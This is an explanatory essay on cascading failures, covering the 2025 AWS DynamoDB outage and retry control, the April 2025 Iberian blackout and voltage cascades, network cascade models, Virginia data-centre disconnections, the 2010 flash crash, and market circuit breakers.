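On 20 October 2025, an outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region took the messaging app Signal offline for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes what happened. The times below are Pacific time.

The trigger came at 11:48 p.m. the evening before, in the automation that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Several copies of one program apply lists of current addresses, called plans. One copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into long delays. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer plan. The first copy, whose check was now out of date, overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second copy, which was clearing away old plans, then deleted the one now in use. DynamoDB's main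 address in the region then led nowhere, and the automation could not repair it. This design flaw appears only when two copies run at the same time with unlucky timing.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., and customers could reach DynamoDB again within fifteen minutes. But customers still couldn't start new virtual machines, the rented computers that run their software. The system that manages AWS's physical servers keeps a lease on each one, a record that it has to renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage, and AWS can't place a new virtual machine on a server that has no lease.

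At 2:25 the management system started to renew the leases. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS says the system had entered "congestive collapse". The recovery work was now causing the overload, as the retries did in the example above, and engineers had no established procedure for fixing it. After trying several other fixes, they limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted selected machines in the management system, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28, three hours after the original fault had ended.

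The delay had left the system that distributes network settings to new virtual machines with a backlog, which it didn't clear until 10:36. Meanwhile, automatic health checks were testing machines that didn't have their settings yet. The results flipped between failing and healthy, so the automation kept taking working equipment out of service and putting it back. This put more load on the health checks, which slowed down and caused more equipment to be withdrawn. At 9:36 engineers turned off the automatic withdrawals, and connections recovered.

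AWS has promised to test the lease recovery process at scale and to use queue length to limit incoming work in the system that distributes network settings. This limit would depend on the state of the whole queue, which can't be determined from any single request.

### Backing off, giving up and turning requests away

A client that retries improves its own chance of getting an answer but takes server time from other clients. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" for this reason. The extra load multiplies when one service calls another. If a request passes through five layers of services and each makes three attempts, a failing database at the bottom can receive 3⁵ = 243 times its normal load. Amazon therefore usually retries at only one layer.

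Backoff makes a client wait longer before each new attempt. Engineers add a random delay, called jitter, because clients that fail together would otherwise retry together. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the current rule for the software customers use to reach AWS. The longest possible wait doubles with each retry, up to 20 seconds, and the client picks a random time between zero and that maximum. After an ordinary error, the first wait is at most 50 milliseconds and the second at most 100, so two retries add 75 milliseconds on average. If the service refused the request because the client exceeded a limit, two retries add 1.5 seconds on average.

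Backoff uses few of the client's resources and works well when the problem ends before the retry arrives. It helps much less in a long overload because it delays retries without preventing them. If 80 new requests arrive every second and each leads to three attempts, the server will eventually receive 240 attempts a second, however long the clients wait between them.

A retry budget limits the number of retries. A talk published by USENIX (2018) described a budget that lets retries make up only 10 per cent of a client's outgoing requests. With that limit, the load in the example could rise from 80 to 89 at most, which the server can handle. The budget in AWS's software starts at 500 tokens, and a retry after an ordinary error uses 14, so in a complete failure a client can make about 35 retries before it has to stop. If all the clients in the example stopped retrying, the load would drop to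 80 and the server would clear its queue of 1,000 in 50 seconds. However, a client with an empty budget reports an error immediately, even when one more attempt would have succeeded.

Each client has its own AWS budget, so the budget does little against many phones that each send one request, because none of them will use up 500 tokens. Like TCP's rules, it helps only if clients adopt it, and customers currently have to switch on the new version themselves.

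Load shedding means that the server refuses requests it can't handle in time, so it doesn't depend on the clients' cooperation. If the server in the example kept at most 50 requests in its queue and refused the rest, it would answer every request it accepted within about half a second. It would again complete up to 100 useful requests a second, more than the 80 new ones, and the retries would gradually stop. This works as long as refusing a request takes the server much less work than answering it.

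The longer an operator waits to reduce the load on a failing service, the further it has to be reduced. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second and starts to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not stop the crashes, because by then most of the servers are down and each one that restarts is immediately overwhelmed. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000.

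Load shedding harms the clients whose requests are refused. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes the option of giving errors to the same group of clients each time, which makes the service unavailable to that group but keeps it good for everyone else. In the AWS outage, engineers began to relax their limits on requests only at 11:23 a.m., nearly six hours after the leases were back. During those hours, customers who tried to start virtual machines often got the message "request limit exceeded".

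## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Power plants disconnect from the grid when the voltage gets high enough to damage their equipment. On 28 April 2025, plants in Spain did this one after another, and the disconnections raised the voltage for the plants that remained. Within about 90 seconds, all of mainland Spain and Portugal had lost power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain.

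The fullest account is a 472-page report published on 20 March 2026 by a panel of 49 experts, which was set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the operators had calculated that morning that the system was "N-1 secure", meaning it could lose any single line, transformer or plant and keep running.

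### Reactive power and voltage

In an alternating-current grid, voltage and current swing back and forth 50 times a second. Some of the power, called active power and measured in megawatts (MW), flows from plants to users and does useful work. The rest, called reactive power and measured in megavars (Mvar), flows into the electric and magnetic fields of equipment and back out in every cycle. Reactive power delivers no net energy, but it strongly affects voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. If an area has more reactive power than its equipment absorbs, the voltage there rises.

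A high-voltage line produces reactive power whenever it is live, and absorbs more as it carries more current. A busy line therefore tends to lower the voltage, while a lightly loaded one tends to raise it. Grid operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, which are large coils, or by having power plants absorb reactive power.

A plant with dynamic voltage control absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises, which is negative feedback. Under the rules then in force, most renewable plants in Spain instead ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in constant proportion to their active power, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a typical setting, a 500 MW cut in output also removes about 100 Mvar of absorption. A plant that reduces its output in this mode therefore raises the voltage, even if the voltage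 is already too high.

### From oscillations to blackout

In the half hour before the collapse, power, voltage and frequency began to oscillate. From 12:03 to 12:08, the Iberian grid swung about every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this oscillation to power electronics in southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, large areas of the European grid swung against each other more slowly, about every five seconds. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing Spanish exports, reconnecting lines inside Spain and changing how a direct-current link to France worked. But these measures left lines more lightly loaded, and the voltage rose.

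At 12:32:00 the voltage on Spain's 400 kV grid was below 420 kV and the oscillations had subsided. The table combines times and amounts from ENTSO-E's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* and Digital Substation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants lose another 208 MW. Local grids draw 317 MW more, partly because rooftop solar panels switch off. |
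| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. |
| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco trips. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip. |
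| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips. |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete. |

By 12:33:18 the grid had lost more than 2,500 megawatts (MW) of generation, about a tenth of what Spain was using. Eleven seconds later, Spain and Portugal had lost their entire loads, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively.

Spain and Portugal had automatic defences to cut off some customers if the grid's frequency fell. A falling frequency means that plants are producing less power than people are using, so cutting demand restores the balance. The defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because the underlying problem was high voltage. Cutting demand also leaves lines more lightly loaded, and the *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute, notes that this kind of defence can sometimes make high voltage worse. The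 direct-current link to France also did what its settings required. It kept exporting a constant amount of power until it tripped, while the Spanish grid was running short.

### How one disconnection led to the next

Just before the Granada transformer tripped, the plants behind it were supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 Mvar. That absorption helped hold down the voltage, so the voltage rose when they disconnected. *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025), a presentation by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, shows the loss of another 165 Mvar in the next large trip. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants, and some of them then disconnected too, which created positive feedback.

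Suppose four plants are absorbing reactive power in an area where the voltage is 434 kV, and each plant that disconnects raises it by 3 kV. Their relays, the devices that measure voltage and open the circuit, act at 435, 437, 440 and 443 kV. A small change elsewhere adds 1 kV. The first plant disconnects at 435 kV, which raises the voltage to 438. The second then disconnects and raises it to 441, the third to 444 and the fourth to 447. If the first relay had been set to act at 440 kV instead, the voltage would have stayed at 435 and all four plants would have kept running.

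Disconnecting makes sense for each plant's owner because high voltage can destroy equipment. Robotaxis that stop when they are unsure and exchanges that halt trading are also designed on the idea that withdrawing is the safe choice. Disconnecting works for a single plant because the grid can normally replace what it was contributing.

Spain had very little margin between normal operating voltages and those at which plants could disconnect. The European limit for 400 kV grids is 420 kV, which Portugal applied, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV on occasion. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service, so some could disconnect at a voltage that the grid's rules permitted.

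The operators also could not see the voltages that the protection relays were acting on. When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV grid beside it was at 417.9 kV, which was acceptable even under the stricter European limit. The relay that tripped the transformer was measuring the voltage on its 220 kV side.

Spain's shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that responds automatically could have limited the rise. The event was also too short to count as a voltage violation on Europe's incident scale, which requires a violation of this size to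 last more than 30 seconds. In Spain the voltage stayed above 110 per cent of its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026).

### Which plants followed the rules

The renewable plants that ran at a fixed power factor amplified the changes in voltage while following Spanish rules. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections at other plants did not comply with the requirements. Some relays tripped at voltages below the legal limits, and some tripped without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. In these cases the relay usually worked as its owner had set it, but the setting was wrong.

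Several conventional plants, such as gas and nuclear stations, also fell short of the requirement to match a reference value for reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time. They faced no financial penalty for this, and the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond to a change in voltage.

For many other disconnections, nobody knows whether the plant complied. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* quotes the panel explaining that owners could not provide fault records and that some equipment's clocks were too inaccurate to establish the exact order of events. Local grid companies had no live data on solar installations below 1 MW.

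The blackout therefore had causes both in individual plants and in the grid as a whole. Inspectors could have found the faulty relay settings by testing plants one at a time, and correcting them might have stopped the cascade early. But a plant with correct settings could still disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, and compliant plants operating at a fixed power factor would still have pushed the voltage up. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power across the grid could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

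### The dispute over responsibility

The panel did not assign liability. pv magazine interpreted the panel's report as spreading responsibility among Red Eléctrica, conventional and renewable plants, and the rules they worked under. Red Eléctrica rejects its share. It attributed the blackout to accumulated circumstances that went far beyond the N-1 criterion (Red Eléctrica, 2025), and in *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) it maintained that the official reports proved it had not failed.

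EPRI's review points to how the grid was run. The number of large plants scheduled to control voltage that day was the lowest of 2025, partly because one became unavailable the night before and wasn't replaced. Operators also carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning. EPRI doesn't assign blame, but two electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and supplied some of its data. Both have an interest in how responsibility is divided between plants and the grid operator.

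Spain's energy and competition regulator, the CNMC, began to open sanction proceedings in April 2026. It had opened 66 by the time it added a solar company, according to Cándido, in *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout*. Red Eléctrica accuses the CNMC of a conflict of interest, because the regulator had been slow to update a voltage-control procedure that dated from 2000. The CNMC's head, Cani Fernández, replied that the existing means of control were sufficient. (Both organisations had experts on the panel, although people from unaffected grid companies led it.)

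The proceedings will not settle what caused the blackout. CNMC (2026) said that some of them concern conduct on other days, and that the alleged breaches do not by themselves make a company responsible for the blackout. On 3 December 2026, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had calculated the first fines and was preparing to notify companies accused of minor infringements. Three cases, including those against Iberdrola and Red Eléctrica's parent company, began in the most serious category.

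Companies are also seeking damages. UA.News' *Repsol подала иски на €120 млн из-за блэкаута в Испании* reports that the oil company Repsol sued three electricity distributors in October 2026 for about €120 million and wants Red Eléctrica held jointly liable. Repsol is among the companies under investigation.

The political argument has been about renewable energy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants. According to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026), ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables. The evidence mostly supports him. Renewable plants did contribute, but largely because of how the rules and their owners had set them up. Solar and wind plants can control voltage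 if they have suitable equipment and settings.

### What models of cascades can explain

The standard example of a cascading failure involves overloaded lines. Suppose five parallel lines, each rated at 100, carry 82 each. If one trips, the other four have to carry 410/4 = 102.5 each, so they trip too. If the lines carry 78 each instead, the remaining four carry 97.5 and hold. The network can survive the loss of one line only if each carries no more than 80, so raising the load by about 5 per cent, from 78 to 82, is enough to turn the loss of one line into the loss of all five. Even at 78, if two lines trip together, the other three have to carry 130 each and also trip.

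Overloads of this kind occurred in the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, after a broken wire put a 400 kV line out of service. A couple of minutes later, part of the system unexpectedly lost generation and other lines became increasingly overloaded, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026).

The Iberian blackout was a voltage cascade, not a line overload. Lightly loaded lines in Spain helped push the voltage up, whereas a lighter load makes the network in the five-line example safer.

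In a more abstract model of cascades, *A Simple Model of Global Cascades on Random Networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts assumed that each member of a network fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours have failed. If the fraction is a quarter, a member with four neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, but a member with ten fails only after three have. One failure can spread through the network only if enough of the members that fail after a single neighbour does are connected to each other. In some well-connected networks, almost every shock dies out, but a rare one of the same size brings down nearly everything. A long record of harmless faults is therefore weak evidence that such a network is safe.

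*Cascade-Based Attacks on Complex Networks* (2002), by Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai, models a network in which traffic always takes the shortest path. Each node can handle its normal load plus a margin. When a node fails, its traffic moves to other paths and may overload the nodes there. In the model, if a few nodes carry much of the traffic, losing one of them can break up the network, while losing a random node rarely does. On a map of the western American power grid, removing one heavily loaded node could cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when every node could handle twice its normal load.

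Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), studied two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications system that controls it. Each node works only if its partner in the other network works and it is still connected to the main part of its own network. In a single random network with an average of four links per node, a large connected part survives until about 75 per cent of the nodes are gone. With two interdependent networks of this kind, removing about 39 per cent of the nodes from one is enough to make both collapse suddenly.

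Critics object that these models leave out how electricity behaves. Current divides among all available routes according to their resistance, rather than taking the shortest path, so a failure can overload a line far away without affecting those in between. Paul Hines, Eduardo Cotilla-Sanchez and Seth Blumsack (2010) compared measures based on network maps with simulations of power flow and found that the maps alone could mislead about which failures matter most. Mert Korkali and colleagues (2017) added more realistic physics to a model of linked power and communications networks. In most of their cases, closer links between the two made the system less vulnerable, because communications also help operators control a cascade. The simpler model predicts the opposite.

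These objections are convincing if the goal is to predict what a particular grid will do. The abstract models still show that small differences in margins or connections can produce very different outcomes. Watts's thresholds also resemble overvoltage relays, and Albustami and Taha use a threshold model in a method for spotting voltage cascades in advance. For each possible event, they calculate the voltage that every relay would measure before slower controls could respond. In tests on four standard networks and a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points, the method flagged every event that led to a second disconnection. But it requires knowing the relay settings, and in Spain many of these were wrong or unavailable.

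### Data centres that disconnected together in Virginia

Large electricity users can also disconnect to protect themselves. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia caused data centres using about 1,500 MW to disconnect from the grid at once. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, described the event in its *Incident Review* (2025).

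A surge arrester on a power line failed. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, causing six brief faults in 82 seconds, each of which made the voltage dip for a fraction of a second. Data centres have batteries to carry them through such dips, but some of their power systems also count the dips. After three within a minute, these systems switch to backup power and stay there until somebody reconnects them by hand. Many centres used similar logic and experienced the same dips, so they switched at the same time, although the grid companies had not disconnected any of them.

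The grid had lost demand this time, so its frequency rose slightly above the normal 60 hertz, to 60.047. The voltage rose to as much as 7 per cent above normal, and operators had to disconnect capacitors to bring it down. There was no blackout, but grid companies plan much more carefully for suddenly losing a large power plant than for suddenly losing this much demand.

In September 2025, NERC issued an alert recommending that, before large users connect to the grid, their response to faults be studied more closely. Grid companies had to report what they were doing about the alert, but the recommendations were not binding. A 2025 Texas law went further in one respect by requiring new users of 75 MW or more to be able to reduce their demand in an emergency. This lets grid operators reduce data centres' demand, but keeping data centres connected through a voltage dip is a different problem.

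### What the panel recommended

PV Tech counts 23 recommendations in the Iberian report, 13 of them directly linked to the causes of the blackout. The most important is to replace fixed power factors with dynamic voltage control wherever possible, so that plants counteract a rise in voltage. The panel also wants grid companies to switch shunt reactors automatically, keep enough reactive power in reserve and monitor that reserve in real time. It recommends that Spain keep its 400 kV grid between 380 and 420 kV, which would leave at least 15 kV between the upper limit and the voltage at which compliant plants may disconnect.

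The panel also recommended that grid companies check protection settings and investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, because these can reveal wrong settings before a crisis. It said small solar installations should be able to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage, and plants should change their output more gradually. It called for emergency defences that respond to fast changes in voltage as well as to falling frequency. Because several attempts to restart parts of Spain had failed, it also recommended that plants able to start without outside power be tested realistically every three years.

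The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no authority to check whether anyone follows them. Spain had already changed its rules to let renewable plants control voltage, and the new procedure was fully in place by 17 March 2026, three days before the report came out. Keeping the grid stable in the meantime has been expensive. *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (Economía Digital, November 2026) reported that the regulator had cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84 per cent, partly because the operator had relied so heavily on gas plants to stabilise the system.

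## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading firms, like power plants, protect themselves by withdrawing when conditions become extreme. A firm that keeps buying while prices plunge can lose millions of dollars in minutes, so its programs stop buying. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, many firms withdrew at about the same time. American share indices, which had already been falling that day, dropped another 5 to 6 per cent in four and a half minutes, then recovered most of that loss within about 15 minutes. No news about companies or the economy explained either move.

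The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate futures and shares in the United States. It traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract was then worth about $55,000. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis as insurance, because they make money on the contracts if share prices fall.

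Worries about European government debt had made traders nervous. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the value of the waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts. Each minute the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the number traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

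| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Fast trading firms are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The fast traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have accumulated. The price falls about 3 per cent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders account for more than 27,000 trades in contracts, about half of the total, but end up with only about 200 more than they started with. The price falls another 1.7 per cent. |
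| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 per cent of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and then rises. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the drop. |

The pause applied only to futures, and some individual shares kept falling. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading, and their staff had to decide whether the prices on their screens were real. Without these firms in the market, some sell orders could be filled only at stub quotes, placeholder offers at absurd prices that firms posted to meet a duty to quote. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at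 prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled them.

### How the selling sped itself up

The program sold more when trading volume rose, which was reasonable because high volume usually means a market can absorb a large sale. But volume counts a contract every time it changes hands. If one firm buys a contract from the fund and sells it to a second firm, which sells it to a third, volume rises by three even though the fund has sold only one.

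High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold most positions only briefly. As the price fell, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. This created a loop in which the fund's sales gave the fast traders contracts to pass on, their trading raised the volume, and the higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (Kyle, 2014) describes the same loop.

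Suppose everybody else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (10,000 + kS) in the next. With k = 5, its sales go from 900 to 1,305 to 1,487 and level off at about 1,640. With k = 20, they go from 900 to 2,520 to 5,436 and keep growing until the order is complete. Sales level off only if k is below 1/0.09, or about 11.

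These numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured k for that afternoon. But the real sale was unusually fast. When the same company had made a similar sale before, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May they took about twenty minutes.

Falling prices also set off stop-loss orders, which are instructions to a broker to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each order protects one investor from a larger loss but adds a seller to a falling market.

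### Why the buyers disappeared

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every E-mini trade over four days, including the account on each side. It identifies 16 high-frequency accounts and a larger group of slower market makers, firms that also buy and sell all day and hold little. As groups, the fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the market makers never more than 1,500. Together, the two groups could take on less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

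A firm has good reason to set such a limit. The fast traders' 4,000 contracts were worth roughly $200 million, so a 5 per cent fall would cost them $10 million. These firms make a small profit on each of many trades and have no need to bet on where the market will be in an hour. They also had no duty to keep buying.

Each firm's limit works well as long as other firms are still willing to buy. Suppose ten firms will each buy 200 contracts. If one reaches its limit and leaves, the others can still take 1,800. If all ten stop after the same fall in price, nobody is left to buy, although every firm has kept to its limit. A firm that wants to reduce its holdings makes matters worse by switching from buying to selling, as the fast traders did when they sold their 2,000 contracts.

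Arbitrageurs, traders who profit from price differences between markets, bought much of what the fund sold. While buying the cheap futures, they sold the matching shares, or funds that track the index, and this spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock exchanges.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the fast traders behaved differently during the crash. They compared second-by-second changes in traders' holdings with changes in the price. While prices were falling, this relationship was almost the same for the fast traders as on the three previous days, but it changed significantly for the slower market makers.

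The fast traders normally traded just ahead of a price move, unlike a traditional market maker, who buys when others want to sell. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34 per cent of the sales that accepted a waiting offer to buy. Their share was 55 per cent of the last 100 contracts sold before the best available price fell, and 15 per cent after the fall. They took the last offers at the higher price before slower traders could withdraw or accept them.

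On a calm day, this makes the price move slightly sooner. When most other people are selling, it uses up the remaining buyers faster. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues therefore concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. The selling pressure came from elsewhere, and the fast traders responded as they always did. The 2017 version presents the same pattern more cautiously and makes no such statement about causes.

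The conclusion is reasonable, but unchanged behaviour doesn't show that the fast traders were unimportant, because trading that does no harm when there are plenty of buyers can do a lot of harm when there are few. The records also contain only completed trades, so they don't show firms cancelling their offers to buy, which was the withdrawal that mattered most. Other researchers can't easily check the work because the account data are confidential and the CFTC closed academic access to them after the first results came out.

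### The exchange's objection and the spoofing case

CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini market, disputed the emphasis on the fund's order. It pointed out that the order made up less than 9 per cent of trading while the program ran and less than 5 per cent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. The program also sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. Waddell & Reed similarly argued that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily, as reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

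These figures are compatible with the official account, in which the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the price reached its lowest point. Its small share of sales in the final minutes is also to be expected from its design, because a program that sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume makes up only 4.5 per cent of the current minute's if volume has doubled.

A trader's share of all sales is a poor measure of its pressure on the price, because the fast traders bought nearly as much as they sold, while the fund only sold. Kirilenko and colleagues found that, during the fall, investors building up large positions sold about 34,000 contracts more than similar investors bought. The fund's sales of 35,000 contracts would account for that whole gap. The exchange's objection therefore weakens the idea that the fund pushed the price down by itself in the last minutes,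 but not the idea that it had already used up the available buyers.

Five years later the American authorities added another cause. They charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with spoofing, which is misleading other traders about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the CFTC (2015), Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders in the order book, always at least three or four price steps away from the best offer so that nobody would accept them. On 6 May it ran for more than two hours before the steep fall, with orders worth close to $200 million. At times these made up more than a quarter of all sell orders.

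James Moser, the CFTC's acting chief economist in 2010, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that the original investigators had the complete order book but did not look for spoofing. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and, according to the CFTC (2016), admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. A court ordered him to pay about $38.6 million and permanently banned him from trading. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that his criminal sentence was limited to a year of home detention, after four months in jail, because he had helped the government identify other cheats.

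The plea establishes that Sarao broke the law that day, but not that his illegal orders were necessary for the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full order book, including orders that never led to a trade, on 34 days. They estimated that adding 2,400 sell orders where Sarao usually placed them lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a per cent). The price fell about 500 basis points in the crash. The timing also fits poorly with his orders causing the crash, because his main program stopped at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, although he placed other deceptive orders until 2:45.

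That estimate is an average, mostly from calmer days, and the effect may be larger in a market that is short of buyers. Aldrich and colleagues also accept that nobody can rule out that some firms' programs treated the distant orders as a warning signal and withdrew.

Researchers built a simulation to test whether the official explanation could work. In it, two fast traders sell whenever the price has dropped two steps in a row, and a third trader represents everyone else. When the third trader took 80 per cent of the turns, none of 100 runs crashed. At 50 per cent, 53 crashed, and at 10 per cent, 80 did. Adding selling pressure like the fund's raised these numbers to 2, 68 and 92. In the simulation, at least, the departure of ordinary traders mattered much more than the large order.

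Investigators can establish from the records who traded, how much and when, but not what would have happened without the fund, the fast traders or Sarao, because nobody can rerun the afternoon and investigators don't have the firms' programs. The fund's order is the best-supported trigger. It is unclear whether a market with normal numbers of buyers would have absorbed it, but the company's earlier sale suggests that a slower program would have done much less damage.

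### Trading halts and price bands

The five-second pause came from a safeguard the exchange calls Stop Logic. It acts when a chain of stop orders, each setting off the next, would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points, or about half a per cent. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then held an auction to find a reopening price, as it does at the start of each trading day.

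A pause interrupts the loop because it stops sales without stopping new offers to buy. The price stopped falling as soon as trading resumed, which is good evidence that the pause helped. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues recommended wider use of short pauses. Aldrich and colleagues were less certain. They found that, from about 2:42, a public data feed was reporting some trades late, so firms could not be sure which prices were current. Shortly after the pause, the feed began to label these trades as delayed, which may also have encouraged buyers to return.

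The stock exchanges had a market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that halts all trading after a large fall. But it required a fall of 10 per cent in the Dow Jones index, and after 2:30 p.m. even that would not have halted trading. Regulators replaced it in 2013. Now a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent halts it again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends the day's trading. The two shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day.

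Price bands do a similar job for each share. Exchanges don't allow trades too far from the share's average price over the last five minutes. For most large companies the limit is 5 per cent during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. With a band around Accenture's $40 price, nobody could have sold it for less than about $38, let alone one cent. Regulators also banned stub quotes.

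Falling prices triggered the market-wide halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not go on to fall 13 per cent on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. However, the group was judging its own industry's rules, and nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

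Price bands on single shares can also deter buyers. On 24 August 2015, SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. Traders value such a fund using the prices of the shares it holds, so buying the fund becomes riskier when some of those shares stop trading.

Halts have another drawback, which economists call the magnet effect. A trader who expects a halt has a reason to sell before it begins, and these sales bring the halt closer. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after 7 per cent. On 7 January, prices reached the first threshold within about 15 minutes of the opening. After trading resumed, they reached the second in about two minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, on its fourth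 day, and acknowledged a magnet effect.

Chinese shares were falling for other reasons too, so the episode doesn't show how much the rule added. But Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found the same effect in a theoretical model, where a price approaching the threshold is more likely to reach it than in a market without a halt. China's thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, while the American ones are six or seven apart, which gives buyers more room to return.

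### Automated selling in 2025, and similar AI models

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, forced sales closed about $20 billion of positions that traders had bought with borrowed money. CVJ.CH's *Krypto Flash Crash Recap* (2025) reports that large traders had already withdrawn when these automatic sales began. Some smaller coins fell by up to 90 per cent on individual exchanges and were trading about 50 per cent higher a few minutes later. Bitcoin and Ethereum, the largest coins, moved in a more orderly way.

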